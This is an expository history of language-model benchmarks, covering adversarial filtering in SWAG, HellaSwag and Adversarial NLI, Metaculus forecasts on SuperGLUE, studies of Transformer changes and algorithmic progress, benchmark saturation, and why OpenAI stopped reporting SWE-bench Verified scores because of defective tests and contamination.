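*SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) used the method to build a test of common sense. Each of its 113,000 questions gives the start of a scene and four possible continuations. After "On stage, a woman takes a seat at the piano", the right choice is that she nervously sets her fingers on the keys. In one of the wrong choices, she sits on a bench while her sister plays with a doll.

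The right endings came from real video captions. For the wrong ones, a small language model wrote 1,023 candidates per caption, and a program chose among them in repeated rounds:

1. It split the questions at random, 80% for training and 20% for testing.
2. It trained simple classifiers on the larger part to tell real endings from machine-written ones by their style, such as length and word choice.
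3. On the smaller part, it replaced wrong endings that the classifiers had spotted with ones they found more convincing.

The classifiers' accuracy fell from about 60% to nearly chance. Crowdworkers then removed endings that were gibberish. In August 2018, people got 88% of the questions right, and no model reached 60%.

BERT got over 86% two months later. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) investigated why in *HellaSwag*. BERT still scored 74.8% when they trained and tested it on the four endings without the scene. When they also shuffled the words in each ending, it scored 60.4%, more than the best earlier system had scored on the full, unshuffled questions. BERT had mostly learned to recognise the style of the small language model, a style that the filter's simple classifiers had been too weak to detect.

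A stronger filter alone could not have made SWAG hard for BERT. When Zellers and colleagues used BERT itself to filter endings written by the old language model, its accuracy never fell below about 75%, because all the candidates were too easy to recognise as machine-written. With endings written by GPT, its accuracy fell below 30%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

They therefore built HellaSwag using GPT to write the wrong endings and BERT to filter them, and added longer passages from the how-to site WikiHow. On its 70,000 questions, BERT scored 47.3% and people scored 95.6%. Part of this gap exists because the questions were selected to be hard for BERT and easy for people. On the video captions, people at first picked the real ending only 60% of the time. The team raised this to 94% by replacing machine-written endings that people found realistic and keeping the scenes with the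 highest agreement.

HellaSwag stayed hard for longer than SWAG, but OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 95.3% on it in March 2023, level with people. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025) describes how grammar mistakes and nonsensical text can distort HellaSwag scores. A mistake in the right answer makes a question harder, and an absurd wrong answer makes it trivial. A question does not measure common sense if a model can find the answer without reading the scene.

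### People against the model

In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) had people write the sentences instead of a machine. Each worker received a passage and a label, such as "entailment", and had to write a sentence that fit the label but that the model would label differently. The worker saw the model's answer at once and could try again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later rounds. Other workers then checked the sentences the model had mislabelled.

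In one passage, a goose ran onto a rugby field while the crowd chanted its name. The worker wrote that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. That statement follows from the passage, but the model classified it as something that might or might not be true.

Workers tried to fool BERT in the first of three rounds and a group of RoBERTa networks in the second. For the third, the team also trained the RoBERTa networks on data from the earlier rounds and used more varied texts. Fooling the models became harder, though ordinary workers could still do it in a few minutes. Confirmed successes fell from 18% of attempts in the first round to 8% in the second and 9% in the third, while the average time per success rose from 199 seconds to 355 and then fell to 284.

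| Test | Released | Filtered against | People | Best model at release | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAG | August 2018 | Simple style classifiers | 88% | Under 60% | 86.6% (BERT, October 2018) |
| HellaSwag | May 2019 | BERT | 95.6% | 47.3% | 95.3% (GPT-4, March 2023) |
| Adversarial NLI | October 2019 | BERT, then RoBERTa | No separate score | 55.1% | At most 70% (November 2024) |

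Adversarial NLI stayed difficult the longest. According to *Lost in Inference* (2024), even the largest models tested, including the 405-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, did not exceed 70% accuracy on it five years after its release. Much stronger models have come out since, so this figure is a poor guide to performance in late 2026. The highest achievable accuracy is also unclear. On MNLI, the models' average accuracy rose by more than five points when the same study replaced the official labels with the majority view of 100 people.

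### Harder, or only different?

Bowman and Dahl objected that such tests reward models for being different from the model used to build the test, whether or not those models are better. Suppose two models each get 900 of 1,000 questions right, and their mistakes are unrelated. On a test made from the 100 questions the first model got wrong, the first scores 0% and the second scores about 90%. If half of the second model's mistakes were the same as the first's, it would score 50%. Either way, the second model scores higher, although the two are equally good.

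The table shows a real example from Nie and colleagues' results, for networks trained only on the older datasets SNLI and MNLI.

| Network | MNLI | Round 1, written against BERT | Round 2, written against RoBERTa | Round 3, written against RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.7% | 0.0% | 28.9% | 28.8% |
| RoBERTa | 90.8% | 47.6% | 25.4% | 22.1% |

RoBERTa scores higher than BERT on MNLI and much higher on the questions written to fool BERT, but BERT scores higher on the questions written to fool RoBERTa. The third round has 1,200 test questions, so the gap in that round is too large to be due to chance.

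The objection has limits, because both networks scored below 33%, the level of guessing, in the last two rounds, so the workers had evidently found weaknesses that the two shared. Training on the new examples also helped every network. Bowman and Dahl also pointed out that filtering can remove examples of whatever the opponent already does well, so a later model could get worse at those skills without its score falling.

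Kiela and colleagues tried to meet such objections with Dynabench, a website where people keep writing new questions to try to fool current models. They proposed using several models of different designs, so that a test would depend less on the quirks of any one. They also recommended testing new models on all the earlier rounds and on ordinary test sets. They conceded that they could not include future models, but hoped that good models make similar enough mistakes for current ones to serve as substitutes.

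The method costs more, at about $1 per example for Adversarial NLI against 50 to 64 cents for SNLI and MNLI, though the extra cost may be worth it for a test that lasts several times as long. Bowman and Dahl saw a use for a different kind of contest, in which people try to fool several systems and each system is scored on how hard it is to fool. This avoids much of the problem, since every system faces questions written to fool it.

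### Three forecasts about SuperGLUE

Metaculus is a website that combines its users' predictions about future events into a community forecast. On 9 August 2019 it opened *By May 2020, will a single language model obtain an average score* (2019), a question about whether a model would score at least 90 on SuperGLUE. The community forecast was an 85% chance of yes, but the answer turned out to be no.

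The Brier score measures such an error. With p for the forecast probability and o for the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), it is

(p − o)² = (0.85 − 0)² ≈ 0.72

A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. An uninformed forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25, much better than the community did on this question. If a model had reached 90 in time, the community would have scored 0.02.

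The 85% forecast may not date from August, because the question stayed open until 30 December, more than two months after T5 had reached 88.9. Metaculus gives the community a score of −125.7, averaged over the time the question was open. The site's formula for yes-or-no questions is 100 × (1 + log₂ q), where q is the probability given to the actual outcome, so a steady forecast of 85% would have scored −173.7. The average forecast was therefore probably nearer 79%, and people may well have become more confident after T5.

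That would have been understandable, because the record had just risen by more than four points in one step, and a model needed only 1.1 more points in about six months. But the target was slightly above the human score, and at that level several tasks had little room left for improvement. No system reached it until around the turn of 2021, about eight months too late.

A year later, Barnett (2020) asked Metaculus users *When will a language model meet or exceed the human baseline*. Their median forecast was 11 March 2021, 71 days after the actual date of 30 December 2020. The forecast was slightly late but reasonable, since the result fell just inside its middle half, which Metaculus gives as 26 December 2020 to 28 June 2021.

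Metaculus (2020) opened a third question that December, on what the best SuperGLUE score would be on 14 June 2021. The community's median forecast was 90.5, and the result was 90.4. This accuracy is less impressive because forecasts stayed open until 13 February 2021, and DeBERTa's ensemble had reached 90.3 in early January. Predicting no change from that score would have been off by 0.1. Metaculus's unrounded median, 90.46, was off by about 0.06. The forecasters did recognise that the fast gains were over, which the 85% forecast had missed.

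Three questions are far too few to judge the forecasters. People whose 85% forecasts are perfectly calibrated are still wrong 15% of the time, and if they make three unrelated forecasts of that kind, the chance of at least one miss is

1 − 0.85³ ≈ 39%

These three were also related, since they all concerned one benchmark and probably attracted some of the same people. One of the two wrong forecasts was too optimistic about the speed of progress and the other was slightly too pessimistic, so they do not point to a consistent bias. But they show that a confident group of 74 forecasters could be wrong about a gain of just over a point.

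Other questions from the period can't settle the matter. *What will be the best score in the 2019/2020 Winograd Schema AI* (Anthony, June 2018) asked about a contest on pronouns like those in WSC. The community forecast 88.7, but Metaculus resolved the question as ambiguous. *When will AI achieve superhuman few-shot performance on SuperGLUE?* (2020) concerned models that see only a handful of worked examples. The median forecast was 30 June 2023, with an interquartile range from June 2022 to March 2025. Forecasters were much less sure about this newer way of using models than about the next leaderboard score.

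### Guesses about the longer run

Some researchers had drawn much larger conclusions from single results. Days after T5 came out, Anya Belz opened a conference on language generation by asking whether T5 had just solved the field's general problem. Gruetzemacher and Paradice (2021), in *Deep Transfer Learning & Beyond*, report that she asked this seriously and "with a sense of dismay".

GPT-2 had set off a similar discussion in February 2019, when members of an online forum debated whether it should change their timelines, meaning their estimates of when AI would match people in all areas. One member thought it barely affected the chances of that happening in the following year, because the system did not reason about the consequences of actions. But he now expected such AI sooner, because if simple methods and a great deal of computation could do this much, one new idea for reasoning might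 be enough to reach it.

Another member distrusted the sample stories because a company can pick its best ones, but he noted that OpenAI had also published a large batch of unselected text. He gave more weight to the benchmark records, which are harder to cherry-pick. Sebastian Ruder warned that the earlier record holders had trained on much less text, which suggests that the records deserved some caution too.

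Nobody in the exchange gave a date or a probability for human-level AI, so their views can't be scored the way the SuperGLUE forecasts can. The argument about one missing idea could be right whether finding that idea took two years or twenty. A third member added that OpenAI's decision to withhold the full model made it harder for outsiders to judge how good it was, and therefore how far to revise their estimates.

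## From 2020: which of the 2018–2019 results proved to matter

GPT-2 never appeared on the GLUE leaderboard, but it influenced today's general-purpose language models more than most of the 2019 record holders did. OpenAI published GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, in May 2020 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020). GPT-3 kept the basic design but had 175 billion parameters, up from 1.5 billion. It scored 71.8 on SuperGLUE, a little above BERT's 69.0 but 17 points below the leading system, Google's T5.

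### GPT-3 on SuperGLUE

Brown and colleagues used few-shot prompting instead of fine-tuning GPT-3. They put a few solved examples into the model's input, followed by a new question, and let the model continue the text, without changing its weights. GPT-3 got 32 examples for each SuperGLUE task, or 256 in all, while BERT had been fine-tuned on about 125,000.

| Task | GPT-3, 32 examples | BERT, fine-tuned | Best fine-tuned system |
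|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 76 | 77 | 91 |
| CB | 64 | 80 | 95 |
| COPA | 92 | 71 | 95 |
| MultiRC | 53 | 47 | 75 |
| ReCoRD | 91 | 72 | 93 |
| RTE | 69 | 72 | 93 |
| WiC | 49 | 70 | 76 |
| WSC | 80 | 65 | 94 |
| **Average** | **71.8** | **69.0** | **89.0** |

GPT-3 beat BERT on four of the eight tasks and came close to T5 on two, COPA and ReCoRD. On WiC, the word-sense task, it did no better than guessing, whatever phrasing the researchers tried. It was generally weak at comparing two sentences.

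GPT-3 had about 500 times as many parameters as BERT and beat it by less than three points, an unimpressive leaderboard result. But GPT-3 needed only a prompt, which anyone can write in a few minutes, whereas fine-tuning needs a new labelled dataset for every task, often with thousands of examples. Brown and colleagues also argued that a model fine-tuned on a narrow dataset may learn shortcuts that work only on that dataset, and they cited HANS and the argument test that BERT had passed without using the argument.

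GPT-3 could also do things that no GLUE task measured. It got every two-digit addition right and 80% of three-digit ones, while a version with 13 billion parameters got only about half of the two-digit ones right. Memorisation can't explain much of this, since a search of the training text found only 17 of 2,000 three-digit additions. When readers had to judge whether short news articles were written by GPT-3 or by a human, they were right 52% of the time, barely better than guessing.

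Chris Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania tried GPT-3 on the subjects of his recent students' dissertations. He told Quanta Magazine (2025) that he could probably reproduce five years of a student's work in a month. Quanta interviewed 19 language researchers for its oral history of the period. Christopher Potts of Stanford gave the model logic questions to show that it was a "party trick", but had to tell his group that it was much more.

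It is less clear that predicting the next word was essential to the SuperGLUE result. *It's Not Just Size That Matters* (2020) describes a method for much smaller models that turns each question into a text with a blank to fill in. BERT-style models already learn to fill in blanks during pretraining. The method used the same number of labelled examples as GPT-3, but also up to 20,000 unlabelled ones per task.

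*BERTs are Generative In-Context Learners* (2024) reports that the largest DeBERTa, the BERT successor that passed the human average on SuperGLUE, clearly beat a GPT-3 version of similar size when both received only prompts and no extra training. With a few examples in the prompt, DeBERTa scored slightly above fine-tuned BERT and not far below the full GPT-3, which has more than a hundred times as many parameters. Fine-tuning the same DeBERTa still raised its score by over 20 points, so prompting was a poor way to win a leaderboard with either kind of model.

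### What people could have seen in 2019

The GPT-2 paper's comparison of model sizes already contained the evidence for GPT-3's approach. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, perplexity fell from 35.1 for the smallest of the four versions to 15.6, 10.9 and 8.6 for the successively larger ones, although none had trained on the task.

The absolute results were still poor. GPT-2's 55 F1 on CoQA, the conversation test, was more than 35 points behind the best system by 2020, and it correctly answered only 4% of the questions in another dataset, Natural Questions. Anyone who judged GPT-2 by rank would have dismissed it. Its improvement with size was more promising, but the largest version was only 13 times the size of the smallest, so it was uncertain whether the trend would continue for another factor of a hundred. GPT-3 later scored 81.5 on CoQA, also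 without any examples.

Some people took the gamble on scaling seriously. The essayist Gwern Branwen wrote in *2019 News*, his review of the year, that "the theme of 2019 was scaling". His examples included GPT-2, image generators and game-playing systems. He also noted that the year's most discussed essay was "The Bitter Lesson", in which Rich Sutton argues that general methods that exploit more computation eventually beat methods built on human expertise.

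Branwen's reading of language models has held up very well. But he went much further, writing that training huge numbers of simple units on many kinds of task could lead to artificial general intelligence without a new paradigm. The results of 2019 were thin evidence for that. He also admitted that self-driving cars, another use of neural networks, remained "a bitter mystery".

Many academic researchers had expected less of the Transformer. Ray Mooney of the University of Texas told Quanta Magazine that he had thought it conceptually wrong for language and hadn't realised what it could do with a lot of data. Thomas McCoy, who later helped build HANS, remembered his research team dismissing Transformers in 2017 as "a flash in the pan".

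Samuel Bowman, who often checked new leaderboard entries himself, recalled noticing that more and more of them were "old or simple ideas scaled up". He came to think that scale would mainly determine how far Transformers could go, though people around him usually assumed that they would not get much better than BERT without new breakthroughs. Julian Michael, then a doctoral student, saw the same pattern in the entries and found it uninteresting.

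People gave these accounts from memory at least five years later, when everyone knew how things had turned out. Still, Bowman's account fits the gains that the RoBERTa and T5 papers reported from longer training.

Even GPT-3 did not settle which of the earlier results mattered. Researchers had to pay for access to it, and Bowman recalled that for a while the field frowned on studies mainly about it. Anna Rogers considered making another benchmark but decided that testing a company's model was free product testing, not research. When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, whole lines of work lost their purpose, and researchers at a conference the following week asked whether it would be the last conference of its kind.

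### Rerunning the architectural changes

While models grew, researchers kept proposing changes to the Transformer itself. Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, compared about 50 variants. Each variant modified a 223-million-parameter model similar to the T5 baseline. They pretrained every variant on the same web text for the same number of steps. With a few exceptions, they kept either the number of parameters or the amount of computation roughly equal. They kept the other training settings fixed. They then fine-tuned each variant on SuperGLUE, a summarisation task and a question-answering task, and separately trained each one on translation.

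| Change to the model | Parameters | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 223 million | 1.838 | 71.7 |
| GeLU, a different function in each unit | 223 million | 1.838 | 75.8 |
| SwiGLU, a function with a learned gate | 223 million | 1.789 | 76.0 |
| Simpler normalisation (RMS norm) | 223 million | 1.821 | 75.5 |
| Switch Transformer, which uses only part of the network for each word | 1.1 billion | 1.758 | 75.4 |
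| Evolved Transformer, designed by automated search | 217 million | 1.863 | 73.7 |
| Same weights in every layer | 65 million | 2.164 | 64.5 |
| Same weights in every layer and a smaller word table | 45 million | 2.183 | 60.8 |

Narang and colleagues concluded that most of the changes did not meaningfully improve performance. Those that helped were mostly small, added parameters or running time, or came from people who had worked with the same software. Only 15 of the 51 variants in their results had a lower pretraining loss than the unchanged model, a few of them by very little.

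The count is different on SuperGLUE, where 28 variants scored above the unchanged model. Some of these gains are probably noise. GeLU, for example, gained four points although its pretraining loss was identical. Each score also comes from the best version saved during fine-tuning, and the researchers did not report how much scores varied between runs.

The two rows on shared weights show tests of the main ideas behind ALBERT. Sharing weights across layers lowered the score by seven points here and did not reduce computation. The ALBERT paper also reported lower scores with sharing, so ALBERT's records probably came more from its extra width and computation than from sharing itself.

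Narang and colleagues did not retune the settings for each variant, which weakens their study. To see how much this mattered, they tried 25 settings for the Universal Transformer, a 2018 design that applies one layer repeatedly. This lowered its loss early in training from 2.40 to 2.265, still higher than the standard model's 2.182. They argue that a truly useful change should work without much retuning. They also asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the code, and all six who replied confirmed that it was correct.

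The small size of the models is a more serious limitation, since some changes might help only in larger ones. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with 19 newer changes in models with 1.2 billion parameters. The standard model averaged 48.3% on 12 tests, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points across three runs. Six changes beat it by more than two standard deviations, but an occasional lucky result is to be expected in 19 comparisons. After a correction for this, two changes were still significantly better, by 0.9 and 0.7 points. The change that gained 0.7 points failed to train at 3 billion parameters in all three attempts. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the noise, so even the 0.9-point gain is less certain than its statistical significance implies.

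Researchers did adopt some of the small changes that had done well in 2021. For example, the standard model in Zhao and colleagues' study already used SwiGLU. None of this directly tests XLNet's shuffled word order or BERT's hidden words, which affect what a model learns to predict rather than how its layers work.

### How much came from the Transformer

Narang and colleagues took the Transformer as given. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, tried to estimate what it was worth, along with everything else that made training more efficient. They collected results for 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023, all tested on predicting words in Wikipedia articles or news text. They then fitted an equation to the results:

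loss = A / (N × e^(at))^α + B / (D × e^(bt))^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text and t is the time in years. A, B, α and β are constants that describe how the loss falls as models and datasets grow. The numbers a and b measure progress in methods. If they are positive, a model from a later year performs as though it had more parameters and more text than it has.

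On this estimate, the computation needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval: 5 to 14 months). At that rate, a result that took 80 days of computing would take 10 days two years later. Over nine years, the computation needed would fall by a factor of about 22,000. But the computation that developers used grew about a millionfold over the same period. Ho and colleagues attribute 60–95% of the improvement to this growth and the rest to better methods.

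They estimated the Transformer's contribution by letting it reduce the loss by a fixed proportion. It turned out to be worth 7.2 times as much computation, with a wide confidence interval of 3.3 to 45.7. To find its share of a total built up by multiplication, they compared logarithms:

log 7.2 / log 22,000 ≈ 20%

All of this is uncertain because the data are observational. New methods and larger training runs usually arrived together, and the equation cannot separate the effect of better methods from that of better text. It also assumes that everyone's methods are equally good on a given date. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho describes Parker Whitfill's objection that this assumption could make the estimated rate as much as nine times too fast. Ho calls the objection potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal".

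In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) instead ran experiments, training small models with and without particular innovations and measuring how much computation each needed to reach the same loss. Most changes made since 2017 each saved less than half of the computation. Together with the switch from LSTMs, the older networks used in ULMFiT and ELMo, the changes cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.9 in very small models. The separate savings multiply to a factor of 21.7, so the benefits partly overlapped.

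This left most of the 22,000 unexplained, so they tested whether some gains grow with scale. Suppose that an LSTM's avoidable loss falls with computation C as k₁C^(−a), and a Transformer's as k₂C^(−b). If the Transformer matches the LSTM using only C/f, then

f = (k₁/k₂)^(1/b) × C^(1 − a/b)

The saving f is the same at every scale if the two exponents are equal, and grows with scale if b is larger. The experiments pointed to a larger b for Transformers, and the saving rose from about 8 times to about 29 times over the range tested. But a 2017-style Transformer and a modern one had nearly equal exponents, so the later changes gave about the same saving at every scale.

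When the calculation is extended to the training runs of 2023, the move from LSTMs to Transformers accounts for a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and amount of text, which researchers at DeepMind worked out in 2022, contributes a factor of 3.7, and everything else contributes a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, these come to about 3,360, and the Transformer accounts for 72% of that on a logarithmic scale.

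The main weakness is how far Gundlach and colleagues had to extrapolate. Their largest models had under 30 million parameters, and the 2023 runs used roughly 100,000 times as much computation as their biggest LSTM experiments. That increase would multiply the saving by 10 if a/b were 0.8, and by 18 if it were 0.75. A better-tuned LSTM might also have narrowed the gap. The two largest contributions still made up most of the total when the researchers changed the difference between the exponents by 25% either way.

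The two studies therefore disagree greatly about how much the Transformer was worth. For training runs of about 10²² operations, Ho and colleagues estimate a factor of 6.6, and Gundlach and colleagues 352. Much of the difference comes from their assumptions. In their equation, Ho and colleagues attribute steady improvement to the passing of time. If the Transformer's advantage grew as developers used more computation each year, they would attribute much of that growth to new discoveries.

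Better text may account for another large part of the progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models with each year's typical design on each year's typical public dataset. Between 2019 and 2025, better datasets reduced the computation needed by a factor of 12.0, and better designs and training settings reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The comparison starts with GPT-2, so it excludes any gain from the Transformer itself. They add that later design changes may have helped mainly by making very large training runs possible, a benefit that an experiment with small models cannot measure.

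In all the controlled experiments, most changes to the Transformer after 2017 brought small savings. The experiments also suggest why the important one was hard to recognise. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an advance whose benefit grows with scale can look modest in the experiments researchers can afford when it is new. Leaderboards have the same limitation, because they rank systems at the sizes their developers happened to use.

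### Where BERT-style models are still in use

BERT remained in use after the field turned to GPT-3. It is an encoder, a model that takes in a whole text at once and turns it into a vector, a list of numbers that another program can use. A search engine can compute a vector for each of its documents in advance. When a query arrives, the encoder computes a vector for it, and the engine returns the documents whose vectors are most similar. An encoder with a few hundred million parameters needs very little computation to do this.

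At the end of 2024, more than half of the 100 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, were encoders for search (Warner, Chaffin and colleagues, 2024, *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer*). Many systems still ran on the original BERT. Encoders also sort texts into categories, block harmful requests to chatbots and find the documents chatbots need to answer questions. Developers use them to filter the training text of larger language models.

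Like BERT, Warner and colleagues' model, ModernBERT, learns by predicting hidden words. It hides 30% of the words instead of 15%, omits next-sentence prediction and accepts 8,192 tokens at a time, compared with BERT's 512. Jeremy Howard, co-creator of ULMFiT, helped develop ModernBERT. *NeoMME* (2026) lists further successors, including EuroBERT and mmBERT, which cover more languages.

Training a model to predict hidden words has advantages for classification and search. *Seq vs Seq* (2025) compares pairs of models that share the same training text and nearly the same design but differ in what they learned to predict. Those trained on hidden words were better at these tasks, while those trained on the next word were better at writing. Training a finished model further on the other kind of prediction did not close the gap.

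*Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (2025) reaches a somewhat different conclusion. In its experiments, models trained first to predict next words and then hidden ones made the best encoders for a given amount of training. The amount of text may explain the disagreement, because models learn faster at first from next-word prediction. The paper recommends that anyone who wants a strong encoder now start from an existing next-word model, since developers have already spent so much on training those.

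The most useful evidence on why encoders fell behind as general-purpose models comes from *UltraBERT* (Park, Lee and Kang, 2026), which trained encoders on up to 8.8 trillion tokens. Scores on GLUE and SQuAD 2.0 stopped rising after one or two trillion, although the models kept getting better at predicting hidden words. A next-word model of similar size kept improving on multiple-choice tests after further training on their format, while the encoder levelled off. The largest encoder had only 1.3 billion parameters and the next-word model came from another team, so these results do not prove a general limit. But they fit the history well, because developers who wanted to spend far more on training had good reason to choose next-word prediction, which kept improving.

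Park and colleagues also found that hiding about 5% of the words was best for classification and 50% was best for search. Their model trains with both rates and scores 91.0 on GLUE, which encoder developers still use in 2026. This score is not comparable with those on the 2019 leaderboard, since even the smaller BERT gets 84.7 in Warner and colleagues' version of the test.

### Leaderboard gains and later influence

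Of the systems that raised the GLUE record in 2019, XLNet made the largest jump, but later encoders returned to BERT's method of training by predicting hidden words. RoBERTa raised the record by only a tenth of a point, but its evidence that longer training helps has held up better than most of the new designs. BERT's very large gain, however, was a good sign of its importance. The last column of the table is partly a matter of judgement.

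| Advance | Effect on leaderboards then | Lasting effect since |
|---|---|---|
| ULMFiT, January 2018 | Records on six text-classification datasets | Pretraining a whole network and then fine-tuning it became standard, but with Transformers instead of LSTMs |
| BERT, October 2018 | Eleven records, including a gain of 7.7 points on GLUE | Its descendants are still common in search and classification |
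| GPT-2, February 2019 | No GLUE entry; records on seven of eight language-modelling datasets | Led directly to GPT-3 and to the use of prompts in place of fine-tuning |
| XLNet, June 2019 | 4.5 points on GLUE, 2.8 of them from one small task | Little; ModernBERT and UltraBERT predict hidden words, as BERT did |
| RoBERTa, July 2019 | 0.1 points on GLUE | Good early evidence for longer training on more text; still a standard of comparison for encoders in 2026 |
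| ALBERT, September 2019 | 0.6 points on GLUE | Little; sharing weights across layers lowered scores in later tests |
| T5, October 2019 | 4.3 points on SuperGLUE | Handling every task as text in and text out is now normal; its code and baseline also made the 2021 comparison of designs possible |

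## 2021 to December 2026: whether tests still fall as fast

Systems passed the human score on GLUE 13 to 15 months after its release, and on SuperGLUE after about 20 months. Test makers later tried to leave models more room to improve. The best system scored 70 on GLUE at launch, while the best models at first scored 44% on later exam questions, 7% on competition mathematics and close to zero on programming tasks.

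### Six later benchmarks

MMLU has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from law to physics. MATH, by some of the same researchers, has 12,500 problems from school mathematics competitions. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions that are hard to answer even with a search engine. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can repair faults in real software. Humanity's Last Exam has about 2,500 questions from specialists in many fields, and FrontierMath has very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems.

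| Benchmark | Released | Best score at release | Later score | Months between | Points per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE | April 2018 | 70.0 | 88.4 (July 2019) | 15 | 1.2 |
| SuperGLUE | May 2019 | 71.5 | 89.9 (December 2020) | 20 | 0.9 |
| MMLU | September 2020 | 43.9% | 90.0% (December 2023) | 39 | 1.2 |
| MATH | March 2021 | 6.9% | 94.8% (September 2024) | 42 | 2.1 |
| GPQA Diamond | November 2023 | 39% | 78% (September 2024) | 10 | 3.9 |
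| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | 33% | 80.9% (November 2025) | 15 | 3.2 |
| FrontierMath | November 2024 | Under 2% | About 40% (December 2025) | 13 | 2.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | About 9% | 37.5% (November 2025) | 10 | 2.9 |

For the first five tests, the later score passed the human standard. That standard was an estimated 89.8% for experts on MMLU, 90% for a former medallist of the International Mathematical Olympiad on MATH, and about 70% for people with doctorates on GPQA Diamond. The dates are slightly uncertain. Google's Gemini Ultra reached 90.0% on MMLU with a method that drew 32 answers to each question, but scored 83.7% in the usual format. The MATH score comes from a sample of 500 problems.

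MMLU and MATH lasted more than twice as long as GLUE, mainly because models started so far below the human score. GPQA Diamond lasted ten months by this measure, but it still distinguished between models for another year or so, until the best scores passed 90%. The last two rows stop in late 2025. Models have improved a great deal since then, so those scores are out of date and both tests may have little headroom left.

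Scores on every test released since 2021 have risen faster, in points per month, than scores on GLUE did. A point does not mean the same thing on every test, and scores usually rise fastest in the middle of the range, where GLUE scores never were. Still, it is hard to see 2019 as exceptional. Tests last about as long as they did then, or somewhat longer, because their makers start with harder questions.

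### Sixty benchmarks at once

Famous tests are a biased sample, so a broader count is useful. Akhtar and colleagues applied their saturation index, which compares the spread of the top five scores with the margin of error, to 60 text benchmarks. They started from 190 benchmarks in 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025, and kept those that appeared in at least five reports and had usable leaderboards. They then added widely cited benchmarks and some chosen to fill gaps, such as multilingual ones. A team of 23 researchers recorded each benchmark's age, size, format and origin.

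Saturation was high or very high on 29 of the 60 benchmarks. The share was 42.9% among those less than two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old, a difference that is not statistically significant. Many benchmarks stop separating the best models within two years, though nearly half of the old ones still do so. Because the study is a single snapshot, it cannot show how long saturation typically takes. A benchmark that developers had quickly abandoned would also be unlikely to reach five reports.

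The count of 29 also depends on the index's settings. Akhtar and colleagues divided the index into five bands, from very low to very high. When they changed how strongly a test's length affects its margin of error, the ranking hardly changed, but only about a fifth of the benchmarks stayed in the same band.

Keeping the test questions private did not seem to help, but only four of the benchmarks were private, so this is weak evidence. It also didn't matter whether models chose from given options or wrote their own answers. Longer tests were less saturated, but this is partly due to how the index is calculated, since a longer test has a smaller margin of error. Making tests longer is still good advice, and it addresses the problem GLUE had with its 146-item pronoun task. Tests written by experts also held up better than crowdsourced ones of similar age.

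### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

In 2019, hidden answers protected the best benchmarks. That works poorly once developers train models on much of the public web, because the training text may include the questions and answers, a problem called contamination. A contaminated model can score well by recalling answers to questions it would otherwise get wrong.

SWE-bench Verified was especially exposed to leaks of its answers into training data, because the original fixes were public years before the benchmark existed. Each problem comes from a bug report in one of 12 public Python projects. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and must write a change that passes two sets of hidden tests, one for the bug and one for what already worked. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 such problems, with three engineers on each, and kept 500 that looked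 fair.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. The record had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI examined 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious defects in 59.4%:

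- In 35.5%, the tests demanded a detail that the problem never mentioned. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct repair failed if it used any other name.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One repair in the original project had fixed three faults, and the problem described only the third.
- The other 5.1% had various defects.

That comes to about 82 of the 500 problems. If a model could never pass them honestly, the highest honest score would be

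(500 − 82) / 500 ≈ 83.6%

and the record of 80.9% would have had less than three points of headroom. The true ceiling is less definite, because a model may guess the name a test requires. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, worth 6.2 points, about as much as the record had gained in those six months. On one of them, the model's written reasoning mentioned that a later version of the software had introduced the very parameter the tests required.

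OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models for up to 15 turns per problem to find out what they remembered. All three had seen at least some of the material. Given only a problem's identification number, Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the description and the repair, including the line numbers. OpenAI chose the strongest cases, so these examples do not show how much of any model's score came from memory.

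OpenAI was not a neutral judge of the benchmark, since Anthropic held the record at the time. But OpenAI had built the benchmark, and it reported contamination in its own model. The research group Epoch AI has since marked the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, where the same probing found fewer and milder cases of contamination. OpenAI also favours tests that experts write privately and grade by hand. Private questions guard against leaks, and careful graders can accept a correct answer that an automatic test would reject, but both cost more. Outsiders also cannot check private questions for the kind of mistakes OpenAI found in its own.

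### One scale from many tests

Replacing a worn-out test breaks the record of progress, because scores on the new one do not continue the old series. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) joins the series together. It gives every model one capability score, C, and fits a curve to each benchmark that predicts how a model with that score will do. Epoch AI uses logistic curves, which are S-shaped. In simplified form,

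expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (C − D)))

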